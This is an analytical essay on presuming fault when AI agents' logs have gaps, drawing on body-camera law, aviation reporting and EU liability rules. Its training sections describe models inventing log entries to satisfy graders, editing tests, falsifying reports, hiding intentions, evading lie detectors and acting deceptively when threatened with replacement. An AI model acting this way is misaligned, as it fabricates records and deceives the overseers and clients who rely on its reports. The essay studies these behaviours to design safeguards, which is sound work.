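The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Havens* (2025) shows the presumption applied to what looked like an honest mistake. Officer Austin Modlin muted his camera because colleagues were having personal conversations nearby, then forgot to unmute it before asking a motel clerk which room Thomas Havens was staying in. Havens had said 220, but according to Modlin the clerk said 223. Her answer was the only basis for searching room 223, where officers found drugs. The trial judge refused to let Modlin explain the missing audio or repeat the clerk's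 answer, and excluded the evidence from the room.

The Supreme Court reversed this in December 2025, holding that because the presumption was rebuttable, the trial judge had to hold a hearing to give the prosecution a chance to rebut it. The justices also held that nobody had to file a report explaining why the audio was missing. That is fair to the prosecution, but it weakens the incentive to write down the reason for a gap while people still remember it. In May 2026, the same court held that prosecutors could not use the usual pretrial appeal to challenge the exclusion of evidence under the camera law, according to the Colorado Bar Association's summary, *People v. Schneider* (2026). Trial judges' rulings may carry more weight as a result.

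In *Havens*, the prosecution stood to lose its evidence because of something a police officer forgot. An AI operator could have the same problem if its legal department faced the consequences of missing records but its engineers decided what to log. Police employers can give officers their own reason to keep records. The Colorado State Patrol warns troopers that the presumption applies "regardless of the trooper's intent" and that they may face discipline.

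Colorado also has separate penalties for deliberate failures. Employers must discipline officers who intentionally fail to record, and may dismiss them. If an officer meant to conceal wrongdoing, the state suspends the officer's certification for at least a year, and permanently revokes it if a civilian died or was seriously injured. Indiana makes it a crime to switch off a camera to commit or conceal another crime, according to *Police Body Camera Laws and Policies*. These penalties target cases where a presumption alone would be too weak, as with the log worth 100.

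*No Tape, No Testimony* (2016), which the ACLU of Massachusetts wrote with a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, made a broader proposal. Judges would tell jurors to infer that a recording of an encounter would have helped the civilian if the police had unreasonably failed to make one. Jurors could also give the officer's evidence less weight. To decide whether the failure was reasonable, they could consider the department's resources and whether the officer had known in advance that the encounter would happen. If the failure was in bad faith, they would have to disregard the officer's testimony about the encounter.

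Police1, a news site for police officers, published an objection to the proposal, arguing that an officer's testimony should stand unless clear and verifiable evidence contradicts it. Fan supports consequences for missing footage but points out that jury instructions would not affect most criminal cases, since more than 90% of convictions come from guilty pleas. Fan also worries that judges will avoid the subject if they have to hold a small trial about each officer's motives. Fan prefers remedies that would favour the defence without any finding of blame.

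*Officer Discretion and the Choice to Record* (Newell and Greidanus, 2018) quotes a stronger proposal from David Harris, a law professor. Courts would accept the defendant's version of an unrecorded encounter unless the police had a compelling reason for not recording and no reasonable person could believe the defendant.

### Do the rules change how often officers record?

Rules about when to record seem to affect whether people do it. *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* summarises a study by Katz, Huff and colleagues (2022) of more than 146,000 incidents in Phoenix between May 2017 and November 2018, all involving officers assigned to wear cameras. At first, officers had to start recording when they made contact with a member of the public, and they did so in 40% of incidents. From February 2018 they had to start when they set out for a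 call, and the rate was 73%.

The summary also reports increases of 315% after the department announced the change and 295% after it took effect. These figures must refer to the odds of recording, because a rate of 40% cannot rise by 295%. Katz and colleagues caution that their findings are not causal and may not apply to other police forces. They did not measure police culture, for example, although recording rates varied between precincts. The new rule may also have worked simply because officers had more time to remember the camera on the way to a call.

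Supervision may help too. After an investigation in Chicago found that 80% of patrol cars' dashboard cameras had no working audio, the police department began random checks and disciplined some officers. Fan reports that the amount of video uploaded after each shift then rose by 75%. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the checks from that of the discipline or the publicity from a national controversy over a police shooting at the time. Gains may also fade. Newell and Greidanus cite studies in which compliance with recording rules fell over time.

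None of these studies isolates the effect of a presumption. The Phoenix rule changed when officers had to record, and Chicago added checks and discipline, but neither changed what a court would infer from missing footage. Colorado's law would also be hard to evaluate, because it introduced the adverse inference within about two years of duties to buy and use cameras. A convincing study would compare police forces that have the same cameras and recording rules but differ in whether they face the inference.

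A presumption may also have less effect on people than on companies. Modlin forgot to press a button, and no legal threat can entirely prevent forgetfulness. Fan concludes that the best remedy is a camera that starts automatically. Operators can automate recording more easily than police forces can, so a presumption might work better on them if it affects the people who choose the software.

### How operators might respond badly

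Operators could respond to a presumption of fault by recording too much. If any missing entry is dangerous and an unnecessary one has almost no downside, the safest policy is to log everything and keep it forever. The same kind of over-preservation led to the current Rule 37(e). Extra entries do not always help the client, who may have to search through millions of them, and they put private information at risk. Colorado lets officers turn off their cameras to avoid recording personal information unrelated to a case, and rules for agents would need similar exceptions.

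Padding is a more serious problem. If a blank approval field triggers the presumption, an operator can have a language model fill in every blank within seconds. This undermines Bernardo and Talley's assumption that shirkers must pay more for helpful evidence. It also brings operators closer to the conditions under which Guerra and colleagues expect a presumption to encourage carelessness. Checking the log against an independent record would expose some of the padding.

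If an operator's own promises define what its records should contain, it could also avoid gaps by making vaguer promises. Zhao's firm, for example, could promise only "appropriate human oversight", and no particular missing entry would break that promise. A presumption tied only to an operator's own commitments would therefore penalise the firms that make the clearest ones. Laws or contracts that set a minimum record for all operators would prevent this.

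Finally, some people would stop using agents. Guerra and colleagues compare the burden of proof to a tax on the bearer's activity, because even careful people sometimes fail to prove their care. They see a possible benefit, since negligence law otherwise lets injurers do too much of a risky activity. But the tax would be heavier per action for small operators. If an independent logging system costs $20,000 a year, it adds two cents to each action for a company whose agents take a million actions, and $20 for a small charity whose agent takes a thousand. The charity might go back to having an overworked employee send its emails, with no better records and perhaps more mistakes.

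### Blame-free reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators often get information about mistakes by promising not to punish the people who report them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

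The most striking evidence comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law protected aviation staff who reported their own mistakes. In *Just Culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes that reports from Danish air traffic controllers then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The rise is too large to be chance, but it measures willingness to report mistakes rather than safety. It is also weak evidence about people who knowingly did something wrong, because the scheme excludes them, so they have the least to gain from reporting.

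Operators might report more record-keeping failures if the reports did not count against them. Many of these failures would be worth knowing about, such as a logging program that drops entries under heavy load, because other operators may use the same program. Under a presumption of fault, an operator who discovered the problem would have a reason not to report it.

Aviation supplements voluntary reports with compulsory recording. Airliners must carry flight recorders that crews may not switch off, but FAA rules bar the agency from using cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

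A similar combination could give an operator reason to keep a damning log. Suppose that an operator who promptly produced the log paid 60 instead of 100, because the regulator waived its fine while clients still received full compensation. With the presumption, a gap would cost 70, so the operator would do better to keep the log and report the failure. Without the presumption, a gap would cost only 20, so the same leniency would not be enough to make keeping the log worthwhile. If the scheme excluded deliberate misconduct, an operator who had committed it would still pay 100 for producing the log and would still want to destroy it.

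## How would the rule affect a model trained or judged under it?

A trustee who may have to pay when receipts are missing has a reason to keep them. A model doesn't pay, so a presumption of fault can affect it in only three ways. A developer can build the rule into training, so that runs with gaps in their records score badly. An operator can state it in the agent's instructions. People can also use it to decide which models to keep and trust, which changes the mix of models in use even if no single model changes. Unless someone checks the entries, all three favour records that look complete, whether or not they are true.

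### What a penalty for gaps rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One common method compares each score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task.

Suppose an agent emails a file that a person approved, but the approval server times out and the agent never receives the approval number. The agent's record has a field for the number. The grader gives 1 point if the field is filled and takes away 1 point if it is blank or reads "not recorded". In a group of eight attempts, the agent writes "not recorded" in seven and invents a plausible number in one. The average score is −0.75. The attempt with the invented number scores 1.75 above the average and each honest attempt scores 0.25 below it, so training makes the agent more likely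 to invent a number next time.

If all eight attempts had contained "not recorded", they would have scored the same and training would have changed nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows more generally, in a small simulation, that a trait no attempt displays can become neither more nor less common. A developer who sees no invented entries early in training therefore can't assume that the scoring rule is safe, because the first one may not have appeared yet.

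The same simulation shows that training can spread traits the grader never scores if they tend to accompany high scores. A model can therefore pick up habits that go with fewer gaps, even though it cannot restore an entry that the harness drops. Long runs lose more entries by accident, so a penalty for gaps would favour agents that take fewer steps, including those that skip a useful check. It might also favour putting many operations into one script, which can leave a single tidy entry.

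### Making an admitted gap score better than an invented entry

The grader could compare some entries with an independent record, in this case the approval server's own log once the server is working again. Let *a* be the score for admitting the gap, *c* the chance of a check, and *F* the number of points the agent loses if the check exposes an invented number. Inventing a number scores (1 − *c*) − *cF* on average, so admitting the gap scores better when:

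*c* > (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 + *F*)

| Chance of a check | Points lost for an exposed invention | Score for admitting the gap | Average score for inventing | Which scores better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | −1 | 1 | Inventing |
| 20% | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | Inventing |
| 20% | 10 | −1 | −1.2 | Admitting |
| 0% | None | 0.5 | 1 | Inventing |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Inventing |
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Admitting |
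| 20% | 10 | 0.5 | −1.2 | Admitting |

In the second row, an admitted gap scores the same as an exposed lie. Under that rule, no amount of checking makes admission the better choice, because even an agent that is certain to be caught scores no worse by lying. Credit for admissions is not enough on its own either. Without checks, an admission would have to score more than 1 to beat an invention, and the agent would then do better to admit gaps than to record anything.

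Giving credit for admitted gaps also creates a new way to hide misconduct. If the agent sent the file without approval and the grader deducts 5 points for that, the agent scores far better by writing "not recorded", which earns half a point, than by truthfully writing "no approval given". The grader therefore has to check admitted gaps as well, or score the admission separately from the conduct.

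Researchers have studied the same incentive in question answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines whether ten influential tests use right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing or bluffing. On a question with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four popular tests give no credit for declining to answer. It connects this with an experiment by Yin in which training on one of the four tests, a set of maths problems, led to invented tool use.

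Giving models credit for declining to answer seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes training in which models earned an adjustable reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But those graders could verify the answers, whereas a grader of agents' logs can check every entry only if the operator keeps an independent record.

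Training with an imperfect check can teach a model to evade the check. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that training with a lie detector can make a model either honest or evasive. Deception fell when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from examples other than ones it had just generated, and the training method strongly limited how far the model could change.

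A penalty for gaps has one advantage over lie detection. As Anthropic points out, a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. If a model must record every action, it has to make statements about some things it could otherwise have left out, and an overseer can compare those statements with other evidence.

### Separate credit for confessing

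OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score a model's admissions separately from its answers. After the model answers, a system message tells it to list the instructions it should have followed and report whether it followed them. Another grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the answer's score. A model that cheated therefore keeps the points it gained by cheating and earns more points by admitting it.

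OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. That appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the failures came from confusion, for example over an ambiguous instruction, rather than an attempt to mislead.

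*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) explains why honesty might score best even with a fallible grader. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then scores better than trying to solve the task. If the model is then asked to confess, denying the cheating might also fool the grader half the time, but a model that admits it can show exactly how it cheated. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession scores better than a false one.

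One experiment supports this. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and a weak grader judged both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and eventually it admitted nearly every failure.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical reply that takes its title from the OpenAI researchers' argument, points out that an admission is easy to check, but a false statement that everything is fine is as hard to check as the original work. The reply predicts that the method will work only while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed. The objection applies directly to logs, because an overseer knows what to look for when an agent admits sending an unlogged email, but not when it says nothing is missing.

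A model trained to admit faults in one kind of task can also learn to admit them in another. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model's first answer was wrong in half of them, but it always replied honestly when the user asked whether the answer was true. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret goal, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep that goal confidential.

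Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards, its answers identified the runs with secret goals almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a test misses real cases or raises false alarms.) But the model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. Its admissions also described what someone had told it to do, whether or not it had done it. Such an admission might reveal an instruction to leak a document, but not whether the fourth email leaked it. Chaurasia, Tan and Li later reported that the training also makes a model get more facts wrong on similar questions.

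None of these experiments penalised a model for missing log entries. The models reported on instructions and answers they could still see, whereas an agent may not know that its harness dropped an entry. A direct test would train copies of one agent under the scoring rules in the table, delete some entries at random, and compare every finished record with an independent one. Until someone runs this test, the prediction that a plain penalty would produce invented entries is based on the arithmetic and these related experiments.

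### Does training teach models to follow the grader?

A model that serves its operator and a model that serves its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the operator wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about an imaginary disagreement over coding style. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred one style and users preferred the other, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies' behaviour measures how strongly the model follows the grader.

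The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages. How it sided in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. In the main test, the agent had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task.

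| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In a second test, which is closer to record-keeping, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again made little difference at the early stage but a large difference at the late stage.

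The 9% is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a presumption. If late-stage models respond this strongly when they believe the grader rewards honesty, actually rewarding accurate records might produce them. The 87% shows the danger of rewarding records merely for looking complete. The same sensitivity could also mean that an agent that learned to satisfy a grader may keep worse records where it believes nobody is checking.

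Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in its unmodified version, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2. If learning to invent log entries has a similar effect to learning to edit tests, a badly designed penalty could change a model's behaviour beyond how it keeps logs.

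The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. Baker and colleagues had similarly argued in 2025 that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions instead of abandoning them.

### Stating the rule in the agent's instructions

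An operator who cannot retrain a model can still tell it that any gap in its records will count against it. Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, with erratic results. Models often ignored the preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about them. The size of the effect depended on whether the preferences were stated in the user's message or in a higher-priority instruction.

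OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even changed direction when the researchers added a one-line label that makes models think about being tested. With the statement in the user's message and no label, it leaned towards the grader by 40 percentage points over users and 19 over OpenAI's leadership. With the label, it leaned slightly against the grader, by 5 and 9 points. In some runs its reasoning treated the stated preference as a trap.

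These prompts concerned coding style, and a model might take an instruction about records more seriously. Still, an operator would be unwise to rely on a threat. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which agents facing replacement chose deceptive or harmful actions, so a warning that agents with incomplete records will be retired could encourage the concealment it is meant to prevent. It would be plainer to tell the agent which details to record, and to write "not recorded" rather than guess when a detail is missing.

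### Choosing models by their records

Selection can favour false records even if no model is trained under the rule. Suppose two models each fail to receive the approval number in 2% of runs. The first always records that the number is missing. The second enters a made-up number three times out of four, so only 0.5% of its runs show a gap. An operator who keeps the model with fewer gaps will choose the second. Checking both models' records against the approval server would reverse the ranking, because it would reveal false entries in 1.5% of the second model's runs.

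Developers make similar choices when they decide which version of a model to release. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that follows its grader may score well on alignment tests, so a high score cannot distinguish it from a model that is reliable without supervision. A test that counts gaps in a model's records cannot distinguish them either.

Training may adjust a model thousands of times against the same grader, which gives the model many chances to learn the grader's weaknesses. This risk is much lower when a developer chooses between two finished versions, so it would make sense to keep at least one comparison with independent records out of training and use it only to decide which version to trust.

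### Can an overseer presume disloyalty when motives are in dispute?

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. It proposes that the law either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and compare the conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care. For work that a fiduciary would do, Ayres and Balkin want the highest standard of care, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a person with an agent.

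Courts sometimes require proof of a person's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man who made online threats understood their effect, because people who fear a mistaken conviction may censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs have no liberty of this kind to protect. If they are right, a presumption about an agent's intentions is not unfair to the agent, though it may still harm people who rely on the agent.

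Their argument supports a presumption of carelessness better than one of disloyalty. An overseer can hold that an agent doing a fiduciary's work should have left an adequate record, whatever its motives. But to ascribe an intention to the agent, the overseer must know what it did and that the consequences were foreseeable, and a gap in the record may leave the action unknown. Even proof that the agent sent the fourth email would suggest only that it meant to disclose the document. It could have been acting loyally, in the mistaken belief that its user wanted the disclosure.

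There is a reasonable case for going further and inferring aims from behaviour, as courts do when they infer a trustee's unobservable motives from payments and letters. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without treating the system as a legal person.

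Behaviour can mislead, however. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined models deliberately trained to lie and found that many did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. A post about the study, also titled *Did you lie?*, gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the false statement, or produce the words as a reflex. An invented approval number could similarly be a lie, a mistake or a habit from training. A related difficulty arose in OpenAI's confession tests, where the model sometimes admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

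Unlike a court, an overseer can run the same agent again under different conditions. Suppose a developer runs a copy 1,000 times in situations where a complete entry would show compliance, and 1,000 times where it would show a violation. If entries are missing from 2% of runs in both groups, a software fault is the likely explanation. If they are missing from 2% of the first group and 30% of the second, and the developer has ruled out the harness as the cause, the agent's behaviour depends on what the entry would show, which would be evidence of concealment.

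The test needs a conflict between what the operator wants and what the grader rewards. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about only one authority at a time, and the models assumed the other authorities agreed with it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. An agent may also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

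Even a clear result would not show whether the agent values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to avoid modification, because Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish the two. An overseer deciding whether to believe the log entries for the other three emails may not need to know, because an agent that drops entries when they would reveal a violation is unreliable either way.

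## Who should answer for the gap: the model, the operator or the developer?

An operator can suspend an agent that drops log entries, but that doesn't compensate a client whose document leaked. Only a person or a company can do that. The operator should usually pay, because it chose the agent and controls most of the surviving evidence. If the developer's product caused the gap, the operator should be able to recover its loss from the developer. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019), an independent report requested by the European Commission, proposes a very similar rule. European lawmakers have adopted only part of it.

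### Who can prevent a gap, explain it and pay for it?

Zhao's firm lost its approval log during its own storage migration and let staff use the agent's account, both of which it could have prevented. Companies that used Microsoft 365 Copilot could not have stopped the audit log from omitting file names, and few would have noticed. Anyone running SWE-agent, whose harness discarded some of the model's replies, was in the same position. A model can cause a gap by deleting an entry or deliberately taking an unlogged route, but it can't restore an entry that the harness drops.

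Explaining a gap may require help from both the operator and the developer. The operator can question its staff and compare the agent's log with the mail gateway's. The developer knows how the logging software works, may hold copies of the model's calls, and can run the model again under different conditions.

| | Can it prevent the gap? | Can it explain the gap? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
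| Model | Only in entries that it writes or routes that it chooses | It can suggest what to check, but its account needs other evidence | No |
| Operator | Yes, if the cause is storage, permissions, shared accounts or the lack of a second log | Often, from its staff and its other systems | Usually, or through insurance |
| Developer | Yes, if the cause is the harness or the product's built-in log | Often, if the fault is in its software | Usually, though a small developer may not be able to |

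The developer's wealth alone is a poor reason to hold it responsible for the gap. If the developer paid for every gap, thousands of operators would have less reason to fix careless record storage. Guerra and colleagues' idea of the "best discovery-bearer" supports holding the operator responsible rather than the client, but the choice between operator and developer depends on what caused the gap.

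### What can happen to the model?

The model itself can face only three consequences: fewer permissions, closer review or retraining. The first two need little proof. The poor records would be reason enough for Zhao's firm to require a person to release every attachment until the firm gives the agent its own account. Retraining needs independent evidence of what the agent did.

Some lawyers have suggested giving AI systems legal personality, so that a system could own assets and be sued, as a company can. The expert group considered this unnecessary because existing people and organisations can answer for any harm. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, object to ruling the idea out so completely.

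Even if an agent had legal personality, somebody would have to supply its money. If an operator put $50,000 into a fund for its agent and the law limited claims to that fund, a client who lost $200,000 would bear $150,000 of the loss. Placing the burden of proof on the agent itself could therefore protect the operator at the client's expense.

### The European expert group's rule

The group made four connected proposals about logs (findings 20 to 23). Producers would have to build in logging if the information is typically essential for establishing whether a risk of the technology materialised. The logging would also have to be proportionate, considering its cost and feasibility, other ways to get the information, the size of the risk and the effect on other people's rights. It would have to comply with data protection and trade secret law.

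If the logged information is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume "that the condition of liability to be proven by the missing information is fulfilled". The defendant could rebut this presumption. An operator who had to pay because of it could claim against a producer who failed to build in logging.

The group illustrates the rule with a crash between two self-driving cars that injures B, the owner of one car. Normally the cars would exchange data to settle which enters the lane first. B sues A, the owner of the other car, and A refuses to disclose her car's log. The court therefore presumes that A's car signalled B's car to go first and then went first itself. In a second version, A has nothing to disclose because her car never logged this kind of data. If A has to pay B only because the data was never logged, she can sue the producer.

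The presumption covers only the fact that the missing data would have proved. It doesn't imply that A's brakes were faulty, for example. In the dispute over the fourth email, a court could presume that the agent had sent the document without approval, if a proper log would have shown whether it had. The court would have no basis for presuming disloyalty, because the log has no field for the agent's reasons.

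A duty to keep logs suits self-driving cars because accidents are frequent and often severe, and because logging adds little to the price of an expensive vehicle. The group contrasts them with a talking doll that uses AI. The doll might manipulate a child by repeating brand names, but a log that could prove this would have to record some of the child's conversations, and the group considers the loss of privacy greater than any benefit. A stranger might also hack into the doll, but the right response to that is better security. Since no one would have a duty to log the conversations, a missing record of them would not count against anyone.

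An agent's records can have some gaps that are justified and others that are not. A counselling service might have good reason not to store the text of its clients' messages but could still log when its agent sent each message and to whom. A presumption could then apply to a missing recipient but not to the missing text.

The rule is less clear when records are lost through no fault of the operator. Finding 22 refers to the "absence of logged information", which would cover logs lost because lightning destroyed a good logging system. The group's explanation refers instead to a failure to comply with a duty to log and disclose. The second reading seems fairer, because an operator that had met its duty could have done nothing more.

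The group also expected logs to be safe from manipulation by any interested party. Most agents' logs would not meet this condition, because the developer's software writes them and the operator stores them.

### When several causes or companies are involved

The group also gives the example of a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective, the retailer that operates it may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. Or a hacker may have interfered with it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have hit it. If the causes for which the retailer is responsible are together significantly more likely than the rest, the group would require the retailer to prove that none of them caused the accident.

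By the same method, the evidence on the fourth email is strong enough to make the firm answer to its client, though not to call the agent disloyal. On the earlier illustrative figures, there is a 70% probability that the agent sent the email but only a 40% probability that it deliberately avoided the log. If the only people with access to the account work for the firm, the probability that the email came from the firm's agent or staff is 100%.

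The group proposed a separate rule for products and services that several companies provide together. If a victim could prove that one part of such a "commercial and technological unit" caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but not which part, she could claim the full amount from any of the companies. Courts would consider whether the companies market the parts jointly, how far the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific the combination is.

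This could help the customer in Luitel's example, whose agent bought a shirt against her instructions, if one company sold the agent and the payment service as a package. A shop that accepts orders from any agent would probably not be part of the unit. The customer would still have to prove that something in the package was at fault, which is difficult when nothing links the charge to her instruction.

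### Can a company escape by handing over the whole log?

Under the group's rule, a company that discloses its log does not face the presumption. Bertolini and Episcopo argue that a company can therefore easily satisfy the rule without helping the victim. She would have to find the part of the log that concerns her accident and then pay an engineer to interpret it. If the engineer charges $4,000 and her claim is worth $3,000, she would rationally drop the claim unless she expects to recover the fee. Companies would then avoid paying for many small losses their products cause.

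This criticism is still convincing, although language models have made large logs much easier to search. In Dai and colleagues' tests, models usually named an agent's fault correctly but overestimated how well the log supported their conclusions. A client who relied on such a reading in court could lose to a company whose engineers know the system better.

Bertolini and Episcopo also doubt that presuming one element of a claim is enough. A claimant against a producer normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her loss. If the missing log relates only to the defect, she may still be unable to prove causation. They suggest releasing her from proving either element and letting the producer or operator contest both with other information or a different interpretation of the data. This shift would be much broader than the group's because it would apply even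 to a company with complete records.

Bertolini and Episcopo also think legislators should keep regulating each AI technology separately, as they have with drones and driverless cars, and consider its risks, market and insurance. For agents, this might mean a strict rule for those that make payments and a lenient one for those that only draft text.

### What became law in Europe

The Commission took up part of the group's idea in September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

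The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) is still in place. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and claimants will sue under those national laws.

Under Article 9, a claimant with enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the defendant does not disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. The directive also partly answers Bertolini and Episcopo's objection about raw logs, because a court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form if the cost and effort are proportionate.

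Failure to disclose probably doesn't cover a log that never existed, because nobody has such a log at their disposal. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that defendants may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence they have. Defendants could produce a readable summary of an existing log this way, but they could not restore a missing entry.

Article 10 also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The recitals include products that lack the means of logging required by law. The developer of an agent with no logging could therefore face the presumption if another law required logging. The argument for the presumption would be weaker if the agent lost one entry in a crash, since it did have the means to log.

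For high-risk systems, that other law will be the EU's AI Act. It divides duties between "providers", who are roughly the developers, and "deployers", who are roughly the operators. Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers.

Under the original AI Act, these duties would have applied from August 2026 to systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as those for recruiting staff or assessing creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

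For almost a year, claimants will be able to use the new product liability rules but not the AI Act's logging duty. Even after that, neither law would help much with the fourth email. Emailing legal summaries for a private firm is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but a leaked document on its own is none of these. The directive also lets only individuals claim, mainly from manufacturers, so an operator that merely uses an agent would not usually be liable under it.

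| What went wrong | What European law provides |
|---|---|
| A developer has a relevant log but disobeys a court order to disclose it | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| A high-risk agent has no means of logging, after the duty applies | The court can presume a defect if the duty was meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| An operator deletes a high-risk agent's log after one month | The operator risks a fine, but the AI Act does not presume that the agent misbehaved |
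| A sound logging system loses one entry in a crash | Neither law has a specific presumption |

The European Union also gave its AI Office new powers over some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. The office can order companies to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance, and can fine them for supplying incomplete information. But it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a client with a private claim could not count on getting it.

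If the document contained personal data, data protection law may help her more. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a case in which hackers had stolen data about more than six million people from Bulgaria's revenue agency. The court held that the theft alone did not prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. Under that ruling, Zhao's firm could have to prove that it had properly protected the document, even if no one presumed that its agent was disloyal.

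### American proposals for a duty of loyalty

Some American proposals would place a duty of loyalty on technology companies instead of on their software. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect people's data online should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality to those people. Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act in 2018 to impose similar duties, which the Federal Trade Commission and the states would enforce. Congress has not passed it.

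Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, who may profit when the company uses customers' data against the customers' interests. An agent that steers purchases towards its developer's products would create the same conflict of interest. Proof of that conflict could justify a presumption against the developer, as in the self-dealing cases, even if the agent's log was complete.

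The Data Care Act has no presumption about missing records. Trust law treats record-keeping as a separate duty, so a statute that created only a duty of loyalty would not automatically include the records rule. Congress or the courts would have to add it. California's AB 316 leaves a similar gap because it removes only the defence that the AI acted autonomously, and the client still has to prove the rest of her case.

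### Would strict liability make the question of fault unnecessary?

In an ordinary negligence claim, the client has to prove that the firm was careless, that its carelessness caused the leak and that the leak caused her loss. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the firm's agent sent her document to a stranger, the firm pays, even if everyone took reasonable care. It pays whether or not a person approved the email, so the lost approval log no longer matters to her claim.

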